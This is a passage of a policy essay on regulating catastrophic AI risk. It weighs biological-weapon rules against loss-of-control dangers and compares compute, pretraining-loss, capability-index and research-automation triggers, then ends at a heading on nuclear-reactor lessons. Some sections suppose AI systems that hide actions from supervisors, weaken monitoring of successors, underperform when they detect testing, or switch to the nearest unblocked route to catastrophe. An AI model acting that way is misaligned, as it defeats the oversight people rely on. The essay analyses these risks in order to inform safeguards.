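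The critic assumed, without saying so, that policy work on the threat of biological weapons would otherwise have gone to the general danger. Nobody can know how policy would have developed in 2023 without the biological weapons example, but some governments wrote rules in which it plays little or no part.

South Korea is the most useful case. According to Schwab and colleagues, it is the only jurisdiction in the survey to have written its own binding duties to assess risks before a model's release, since France and Germany get theirs from the EU. South Korea's Framework Act names no catastrophic danger, and its duties concern cross-cutting risk, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. When Korean legislators left out biological weapons, they turned to subjects their officials already knew how to regulate rather than to loss of control.

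The EU, by contrast, included both dangers. Six of the eleven CBRN provisions in the survey apply before release, and five of those six are European. Five of the eleven loss-of-control provisions apply before release, all of them European. A drafter who takes one catastrophe seriously seems more willing to include the other. This is only a correlation, and the same advisers may have influenced both parts of the Code, but it is the opposite of what the critic's assumption implies.

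New South Wales is a partial exception to both patterns. Its framework covers whether a system can be shut down, but the survey found no human uplift test there. Evidently, a government can address control without starting from weapons. But New South Wales did so in a guide for its own agencies, and it did not have to argue with frontier developers.

Without a catastrophe to design tests around, developers seem to test for faults that users have already complained about. The benchmarks measured hallucination, bias and unreliability. If the pathogen scenario had never existed, the time Anthropic's staff spent on biology in 2023 probably would not have gone to evasion of oversight, though some of it might have, because Amodei was already worried about both. The example probably mattered more in Congress, where Romney's framework would have listed only hacking without the weapons.

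Without the pathogen example, policymakers would probably have focused on another concrete danger sooner or later. When Claude Mythos alarmed officials in Washington in 2026, they responded with an order that covered only hacking and was narrower than most of the biological rules.

The critic's assumption is most believable inside a single company in the weeks before a launch, when the same managers must decide which test results to wait for. Developers could help settle the question by publishing how they divide staff and computing time between tests for misuse and tests for loss of control.

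## Whether closing one route lowers the general danger

If developers and governments ensured that no AI model could help anyone start an epidemic, the amount of general danger left would depend largely on who the attacker is. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) analyzes how a defender with a limited budget should protect a set of sites. When damage comes by chance, the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, but when an enemy chooses where to strike, the defender should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

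AI policy faces both situations. Taken together, many people with separate plans behave a bit like chance, but an AI system that compares every route before acting does not.

### Many people, each with a plan

Take three kinds of AI-assisted attack, each attempted by people who want to do that and nothing else. The numbers here are invented. In any year there is a 2% chance that somebody causes a catastrophe with an engineered disease, a 1% chance that somebody does so with a cyberattack, and a 1% chance that somebody does so with another weapon. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

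1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 3.95%.

The total risk is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where p_i is the risk from route i and ∏ means multiplying the terms together. If safeguards cut the biological risk alone by 90%, from 2% to 0.2%, the total falls by 45%, to 2.19%. If the yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would fall from about 33% to about 20%.

Routes that nobody has listed make the proportional reduction smaller. If there are twenty of them, each with a yearly risk of 0.5%, the total risk starts at 13.1%, and the same biological safeguards lower it to 11.5%, a drop of only 12%. But the safeguards still remove about 1.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 1.8 when the unlisted routes are left out. A critic could fairly say that most of the danger remains, but this would be a poor reason to skip the safeguards.

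The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, which they may not be. If a developer released a very capable model with weak protections, all the risks could rise in the same year. The calculation also assumes that a person who can't start an epidemic gives up.

### People who switch

Substitution means that an attacker switches to another route when one is blocked. Much of the evidence comes from the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Strengthening embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing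 Terrorism* describes the switch away from hijacking as one-for-one, leaving the number of incidents unchanged.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention research, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, there were about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they mostly analyse the same events.

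Ordinary criminals are much less likely to switch when one crime becomes harder. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Crime usually didn't move elsewhere, and when it did, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction. Someone tempted to start an epidemic only because a chatbot made it look easy may behave like these criminals, but a disciplined group set on mass murder is probably closer to the hijackers.

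Closing one route might save many lives even if every attacker switched to another. If everyone prevented from starting an epidemic planted a bomb instead, the number of attacks would be unchanged, but a bomb's harm doesn't spread from person to person as an infection does. The terrorism studies mostly count incidents, so they can't show whether the replacement attacks did as much harm. For AI policy, it matters most whether an attacker who gives up on disease can find another method that is nearly as deadly.

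Human attackers can also do research before they choose. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, reducing the deaths it would cause if successful to 100,000, or partly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

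If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is their obvious choice. Protecting heavily against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they turn to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Heavy protection against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting now saves 576,000.

Brown and Cox were writing about terrorists who had no help from AI. If attackers can use an AI model to find out which of their plans will fail, more of them will be able to do this sort of research, which strengthens the case for spreading defences. But the research could also prevent an attack, because if the attacker in the example can research both attacks, there is a 28% chance of discovering that neither will work and giving up.

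### One attacker that takes the best route

An AI system acting alone might know its options far better than a terrorist does. Suppose its best and second-best routes to a catastrophe have success rates *s1* and *s2*, and it always takes the best route available. If defenders block the best route completely, its chance of success falls from *s1* to *s2*, a proportional reduction of (*s1* − *s2*)/*s1*.

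With invented success rates of 0.6 for biology and 0.5 for the next-best route, blocking biology lowers the danger by 17%. If the next-best route has a success rate of only 0.1, equally good biological safeguards lower the danger by 83%.

Lowering the success rate of the biological route from 0.6 to 0.5 protects as much as blocking it completely, because below 0.5 the AI system switches to the other route. To gain more, defenders have to work on both routes. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) gives the same advice for smuggling. If smugglers can see where the sensors are and take the least-watched path, defenders should raise the lowest detection rate on any path.

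Real attackers are rarely this well informed. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) assumes that terrorists sometimes misjudge which attack is best, and represents how well informed they are with a single number, ranging from complete ignorance to perfect information. An attacker might also combine routes. The table shows how much the chance of success falls when defenders fully block the best route, if that route would have worked 60% of the time.

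| What the attacker does | Runner-up works 50% of the time | Runner-up works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best remaining route | 17% | 83% |
| Tosses a coin and doesn't notice the block | 55% | 86% |
| Tries both routes, with independent chances | 38% | 84% |
| Needs both routes to work | 100% | 100% |

The attacker's cleverness makes a large difference only when the runner-up route is strong. When it is weak, blocking biology removes at least 83% of the danger in every row. Disagreement about whether biological defences would stop an AI system is therefore mostly disagreement about its runner-up route. Gavin Runeblade, commenting on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, suspected that arguments about the exact method were really arguments about how much smarter than people such a system would be. A much smarter system would presumably have a better runner-up.

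The last row shows why combining attacks can make an AI system harder or easier to stop. The system is harder to stop if it uses hacking or persuasion as a backup for a disease. But if it needs hacking to disable the defences before the disease can spread, good computer security would stop the biological attack too.

The calculation also leaves out timing. Brown and Cox describe attackers who wait until their chance of success reaches some level. An AI system that acted only with at least a 50% chance of success would do nothing while its best remaining route had a 10% chance. Buterin's hope that defences would deter an AI system depends on this kind of caution. Defences would be less likely to deter a system that expected its developer to replace it next month, because it would have little to lose by trying.

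### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers call a similar problem inside an AI system "nearest unblocked strategy". Yudkowsky's entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work, argues that if people forbid a system's preferred plan, it will tend to choose the most similar plan they haven't forbidden.

In the entry's example, programmers build an AI system to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it tries to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign to make people want it. Each penalty removes one plan but leaves the goal behind it. Eventually the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit,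 and it finds that it could alter people's brains directly.

According to Arbital, this happens only if the system is searching for ways to reach a goal, there are too many options for people to list, and people can't specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because anyone can check all nine squares. The entry compares the problem to how companies often move to something just inside the new rule when a government outlaws a profitable business practice.

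If a rule blocked only named pathogens, the nearest unblocked strategy would often be another pathogen. A rule covering a whole class of dangerous biological work would leave fewer easy substitutes. Outside biology, an AI system would have to find a quite different method, and the calculation with *s1* and *s2* gives some idea of how much that would hinder it.

The comparison isn't exact, because the programmers in the story are changing the system's goals, while DNA screening and clean air make a plan fail whatever those goals are. Physical barriers like these can hold even if the developers got the goals wrong, but the system would still have a reason to look for a way round them. Kokotajlo makes this point by comparing the problem to murder, which societies mostly deal with by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar,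 and that people have to make sure the most powerful systems are well behaved.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which systems people will build. In reply to the entry, Christiano wrote that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a goal subject to a list of exceptions, since such a design looks doomed for many other reasons. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's preferred designs would probably do something similar once someone worked out the details.

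*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is more hopeful. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, its owner can keep adding bans, but a better robot would work out that it shouldn't break vases. Similarly, an AI system that had learned from many specific bans might work out that people don't want it to kill anyone. Commenters disagreed about how far to trust this. One pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple general rules instead of memorising exceptions. Another replied that the simple rule might be the wrong one, such as "do whatever makes people press the reward button". A third gave a real example of specific bans failing. Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, played a naval wargame whose organisers changed the rules several times to stop its strategy, and each time it found a similar one.

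### If biology really is the easiest route

A nearest unblocked strategy is least worrying if nothing useful is nearby. Someone could reasonably think that biology is far ahead of every other route, because nanotechnology may be many decades away and armies guard nuclear weapons closely. The success rates would then be more like 0.6 and 0.1, and blocking biology would remove most of the danger from an AI system as well as from people. The disease could still be only an illustration by the removal test, because that test is about an argument, even if disease is also the most likely way for the catastrophe to happen.

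In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out how an AI system could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They started from the hypothesis that it couldn't. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if the system launched every warhead. Disease was a plausible route, though the system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, but very potent industrial greenhouse gases could be, if the system could secretly produce them on a huge scale.

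On this account, biology has at least one serious rival, though it is slow and conspicuous. The team studied only three known threats, so its work can't set an upper limit on the chance that a route nobody has thought of would succeed. It also considered only extinction. An AI system seeking control might not need to go that far, since some routes that wouldn't kill everyone could still give it control.

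Vermeer's team also identified four things an AI system would need on any of the routes: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. None of these is specific to biology. Removing any one of them would stop all the routes, which work on pathogens alone could not do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly advise in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step can lower the risk from one pathway, but that analysts must check the alternatives and any shared weaknesses before making claims about the total risk.

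The gap between biology and other routes may also narrow. If better AI systems raised the success rate of the next most effective route from 0.1 to 0.5 over five years, the benefit of having blocked biology would fall from 83% to 17%. Those five years would still be valuable, especially if defenders used them to work on blocking the next route.

A policymaker has to plan for both kinds of attacker. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay from May 2023, estimated that if someone develops AGI by 2070, there is a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one by other means, including AI-assisted wars and pandemics. The essay treats the two groups as separate, though it notes that real events could mix them. These estimates are largely guesses, but they can show how to combine the calculations. If blocking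 biology lowered the 6.0% by 45% and the 5.7% by 17%, the total would fall by about 31%. If the runner-up route were weak, and blocking biology lowered the 5.7% by 83% instead of 17%, the total would fall by about 63%.

### Safeguards that cover other routes

Some biological safeguards also protect against other threats, which the argument so far has ignored. Karnofsky noted that many threats call for similar protections, and the security of a model's weights is the clearest example. In the first calculation, weight security would lower every p_i somewhat instead of lowering one a lot. If it cut each of the three yearly risks by 45%, the total would fall from 3.95% to 2.19%, the same result as cutting the biological risk alone by 90%. It would also lower the risk from any unlisted routes that depend on stealing the weights.

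*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends this kind of protection, along with export controls on chips, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. These measures give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, but the paper warns that they are not a permanent solution to misuse. Testing safeguards also uses computing power that could have gone into building better models.

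Weight security helps against an AI system acting alone mainly if the system needs to copy itself somewhere else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that advanced systems will have many ways to influence the world while their weights stay where they are. A system that a company uses every day can write its code, advise its managers and talk to its customers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes treating a model like an untrusted employee. Staff would limit its access, log its actions, watch for unusual behaviour and confine it to secure environments. A company could introduce some of these controls because it feared biological misuse, but they would work just as well against a model attempting other kinds of sabotage.

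This defence of biological rules works only if the safeguard is general and strong enough to stop the other attackers. Security that keeps out amateurs may not keep out a foreign intelligence service. The company must also apply the safeguard to its own use of the model, since an AI system could do damage before any customer sees it. Finally, the model must reach the biological threshold, which triggers the safeguard, before the other dangers arrive.

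### A biological threshold as an early warning

If biology scores rise with a model's general ability, a biological test might also serve as an alarm for abilities that nobody has tested, much as coal miners used canaries because the birds reacted to gas sooner than people did. The test could be useful in this way even to someone with no particular concern about biology.

A good safeguard against biological misuse can delay the warning about other dangers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that general ability rises by ten points a year, that models cross the biological threshold at 50 points, and that they become able to escape human oversight at 70. Crossing the biological threshold then gives two years' warning. Now suppose the developer removes biology papers from the training data, as Soice and colleagues recommended. The model knows less biology than its general ability would suggest,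 so it doesn't cross the threshold until 75 points, six months after it became able to escape oversight.

For the warning to be useful, someone must also respond to it by looking for other dangers. It is wasted if the company only adds a biology filter and carries on. Each threshold can give this warning only once. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past its lower biological threshold, so only the higher one can still warn of anything new, and it gave no warning of the Mythos models' skill at hacking.

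In a more extreme hypothetical case, a developer trains a model almost entirely on software and mathematics. The model does badly on every biology test and would not help a novice make a weapon. But it programs better than anyone in the company, runs much of the company's AI research, and has learned to hide some of its actions from the people supervising it. Chin observes that an AI system could in theory carry out an entire cyberattack without human involvement, because everything happens on computers. This model could do that, or it could weaken the monitoring of its successor.

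The biological threshold would give no warning about such a model. If the company had made its stronger security depend on that threshold, the security would not take effect either. The model might later help train a successor that did know biology and would cross the threshold, but by then the company would be relying on monitoring that the earlier model had helped write.

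## Rules aimed at general capability

Without naming a weapon, a rule could apply to any model that was trained with a great deal of computing power, scores very highly on general tests or does much of its company's research. It could cover a model trained only on software and mathematics, even one that failed every biology test. A rule could also require developers to look for dangers themselves or limit how fast capabilities may grow.

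### Compute

Training compute is the general target that lawmakers already use, mainly to decide what a rule covers. But it is useful only if it tracks capability, and in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that weaken the case that it does.

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) mainly discusses how companies might slow down together. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* highlights the figure most relevant to existing laws: most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

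Under a trigger of 10^26, a model below that threshold doesn't count as a frontier model, however good it is, and California would not require its developer to publish a summary of risk assessments before releasing it. The developer would still be covered if it had trained even one model above the threshold, and Anthropic may well have done so. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26. That developer would have no duties under the California or New York law.

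A threshold of 10^25 operations, which the EU uses and Anthropic has proposed, would cover many of the models that fall below the higher threshold, but perhaps not for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026, an equally capable model would take 10^25 by early 2028. To keep covering the same level of capability, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by six every year.

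A lower threshold also covers more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models near 10^27 operations, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold. He argued that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, make the gap look much smaller, at least for most Claude models. Anthropic's proposal would also exempt developers with modest AI revenue and research spending. That exemption is a weaker answer to Sacks's earlier claim, made in October, that a draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic would adjust its revenue figure for inflation, but that does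 little to offset industry growth.

A company's total compute still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and later stages of training. A trigger based on a company's total compute or research budget may therefore stay useful longer than one based on its largest training run. But it would miss a small team working from a stolen model and cover a rich company whose models were harmless.

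International agreements that rely on counting chips have a related problem. backslashN worries that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, a hidden cluster could be small enough to escape the inspectors. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still need 10^26.

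### Pretraining loss

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted companies to watch a different number. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Testers can then show it text it has never seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each piece that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

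Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits and not train models past them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before the later training that might make a model dangerous.

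Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in that later training. This training is mostly reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
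| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only this score would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress.

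Developers could also raise their measured pretraining loss on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a comic example. An excellent model that never produced the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but Kaplan describes subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or training the model partly for some other objective. These would cost developers almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

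Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning on weaker models, which he thinks is more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and more reinforcement learning makes this worse. He cites four Claude models of the same generation that behaved better in automated tests as their pretraining improved. Four models would fall into that exact order by chance only one time in 24, but the best-behaved, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Better pretraining can also make models harder to monitor, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning.

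Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still favour the limit. They would want a third party to judge compliance, and they expect people to notice blatant cheating and amend the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly.

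### One score from many tests

Governments could instead wait until a model is finished and measure what it can do, but any single test goes out of date quickly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model in 2020 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and companies have since stopped reporting their scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and a law that took effect at 95% would never have applied to anyone.

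The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI avoids this by combining many tests. Researchers assume that a model with capability C will score about 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a test of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fit C, D and a for all the models and tests together, so they can compare two models that never took the same test and add harder tests as models approach perfect scores on the old ones.

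A legislature might use the index as a trigger by applying stricter duties at 160 points. In Epoch AI's list of models released up to 2 August 2026, four have a central estimate above 160. Each estimate has a 90% range of roughly three points either way. The rule would cover seven models if the regulator used the top of the range and none if it used the bottom. The leading score was rising by 14 points a year, so three points is only about two and a half months of progress. That much uncertainty is tolerable in research, but a company's lawyers could use it to dispute whether the rule covers its model.

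Who computes the score matters more. Epoch AI's index gives Claude Fable 5 about 162.5, while Anthropic's own version of the index gives it 169.9, a difference that equals about six months of progress. Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration, so its figure isn't necessarily wrong, but a law would have to specify the tests, the settings and who runs them.

This measure would be harder to game than loss. Kaplan argues that a developer who wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie about the one it has, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching the lie. This argument is weaker for a model used only inside the company. The developer could keep the full version for its own research and submit a weaker one for testing, or the model might underperform if it detected the test's purpose.

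A single score also hides gaps between a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found such a gap in most generations of Claude. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ a lot in how well they hack, and a general index reveals little about how either would behave without supervision.

A deeper difficulty with every general scale is that someone has to choose the threshold. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's loss curve that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. A regulator asked why strict duties begin at 160 points and not at 150 or 175 would naturally answer that models at about that level could do something frightening, such as break into a bank or guide a novice through laboratory work. The named catastrophe is then again the reason for the threshold, even if the law never mentions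 it.

The other main weakness is timing, because a regulator can't score a model until most of its training is over. By then, the model could already have been stolen or have caused harm inside the company. A law could use compute to decide who must test, and test scores to decide what they must do next, but it would still miss a very efficient model that fell below the compute threshold. Anthropic has suggested that lawmakers may, for this reason, later need a trigger based on capability. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for the role they have in such rules.

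### Task length and automated research

METR measures a model's general ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that relates those times to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A rule could require stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reached, say, a working week. Officials can understand this measure more easily than an index score, and it is relevant to catastrophic risk because a plan to escape oversight or attack a power grid would presumably involve long stretches of work.

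The measurement is least reliable where the rule would apply, because few tasks last a week and paying experts to do them is expensive. The software through which a model uses tools and keeps notes can also change its result, so a developer that wanted a low result could submit its model with poor tools. METR (2026) published research on how this software affects results, along with notes on the limits of the measure and a correction to an error in its own modelling. Success half the time may also be the wrong standard, because an attacker who can retry in private could use a model that succeeds far less often, while one who would be caught after the first mistake would need a much more reliable model.

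Automation of AI research comes closest to the general concern. If a model does most of the work of building its successor, new abilities may appear faster than anyone can write tests for them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company track how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A government could require outside review once AI performs more than a set share of the research.

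The share is hard to define, however. If an AI agent writes a thousand lines of code and a researcher spends ten minutes choosing the experiment, the agent has done nearly all the typing but perhaps little of the thinking. A company near the limit could have employees approve each step and call the work human. The best evidence is also commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that its authors could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with legal powers could see that evidence, but the public still could not check the result.

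Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the degree of research automation. Gaming all of these measures at once would be hard, but the rule would have several thresholds and no obvious way to decide what happens when a model crosses only some of them.

### Limits on pace

Some proposals would limit how fast AI capabilities advance without capping the level they reach. They are attractive because they would give people more time to find each new danger, whatever it was. The SAFE AI draft, one of the bills before Congress, would let the government require such limits.

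A cap on a general index is the most direct method, but measurement error makes it slow to enforce. Suppose the law allows an increase of 10 points a year and a company's models improve by 14. If each score has an error of three points either way and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has an error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. After six months the company is only two points over its allowance, so a regulator couldn't distinguish the breach from noise. That would take about a year. Errors that affect both models equally would cancel, making the breach easier to detect.

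Different measures of AI progress can also give different speeds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The general index didn't speed up nearly as much. For 2024, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration on its index and a 40% acceleration on METR's time horizon. A company arguing about a speed limit would prefer the measure that showed the slowest progress.

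Another method is to limit the resources that go into capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their compute and then move most of what they use for this research to other work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving more customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI systems improving AI, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough and want governments to use it to prepare something more lasting.

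Limiting capabilities research requires distinguishing it from other work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could classify that work as either safety or capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that simple disclosure wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but think thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Slower progress would also delay medicines and other benefits, and a country that imposed a limit alone might only let another country take the lead.

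### A duty to look for unlisted dangers

The EU's Code of Practice instead makes developers search for risks themselves. A signatory starts with broad kinds of harm, such as threats to public health, public security and fundamental rights, and lists the risks its model might pose, using published research, incident reports and information from the EU's AI Office. It then considers how each harm might spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and which of the model's abilities, tendencies or connections to other systems could cause it. The developer writes scenarios for the risks it judges systemic and assesses them alongside the four that the Code names. It must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and report the whole process to the AI Office.

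Few rules elsewhere intervene this early. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so enforcement usually can't begin until harm occurs.

A duty to search is weak because a lazy search and a thorough search of a safe model produce the same report, that the developer found no other risks. The AI Office can ask for more information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, but it needs some way to decide that a search was inadequate before the missed risk emerges.

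A regulator could estimate how many risks have been missed by using a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same model separately. If one finds 20 plausible risks, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. Together they have found 23, so only about two are missing. If the lists share just 5 risks, the estimated total is 60, and half of them are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same training and tend to miss the same risks, which is likely in a small field. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing one team from outside AI.

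Auditors could also hide an unusual ability in a test model and see whether the developer's staff find it. This directly measures how well the staff search, at least for the kinds of dangers auditors think to plant. Over several years, officials could check whether the developer's earlier reports had anticipated each serious incident. Missing most of them would suggest that the company wasn't really looking, though a single miss might be bad luck.

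A company can search well and still not know when to stop. Developers could reasonably complain that they can't budget for an unlimited duty, and that an official with hindsight can always call a search inadequate. Regulators would probably respond by publishing a checklist of acceptable steps, which would make the duty fairer but also give companies a new concrete target.

### The large pipe break

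American nuclear regulators organised much of their safety work around a vivid accident and later had to broaden that work. A design-basis accident is one that a plant must withstand without endangering the public. For the water-cooled reactors that dominate the industry, the most prominent was a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Rules adopted in 1974 required emergency cooling systems to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F in such an accident. The rules formally covered smaller breaks too, but engineers expected a plant that could survive the largest break to survive the smaller ones.

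On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened as intended, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve then stuck open, although a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency system started automatically, but the operators, misled by a gauge, thought the reactor had too much water. They cut the flow, and about half the core melted.

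President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. In its report that October, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not intervened wrongly. It criticised the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for concentrating on large breaks. Large breaks happen so fast that machines must respond, and planners had therefore paid much less attention to the operators. A small leak develops slowly, which gives people time to understand it or make it worse. The commission added that combinations of minor faults deserved thorough study because they were likely to happen much more often.

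To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a large break happens once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. Large breaks would then melt the core once in a million years. If small leaks happen once in 100 years and people or equipment mishandle one in 1,000, these milder accidents would melt the core once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as large breaks.

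Probabilistic risk assessment involves doing this sum for thousands of sequences of events. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used the method and found that small leaks and other ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large break did. Reviewers criticised the study for understating its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later made the method look much more useful. The Kemeny Commission recommended more such studies, with special attention to small leaks and human error, and by 1995 the NRC's policy was to use the method more widely in regulation.

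The NRC has kept the design-basis accident, and its 1995 policy uses risk assessment to supplement the older rules. Those rules also helped in the 1979 accident, because the thick containment building, which engineers had designed for a large pipe break, kept most of the dangerous radioactive material inside. Strong security for a model's weights might likewise help in accidents other than the one it was designed for.

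The change in control-room procedures seems especially relevant to AI. Before the accident, operators had to work out which listed emergency they were facing and then follow the instructions for it. Afterwards, the industry wrote procedures around symptoms, such as rising temperature or falling pressure, so that operators could keep the core cool even if they didn't know what had gone wrong. An AI company could similarly plan how to cut off a model's access, restore monitoring of it and find every running copy, whether a thief, a careless employee or the model itself caused the problem.

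### What reactors had that AI lacks

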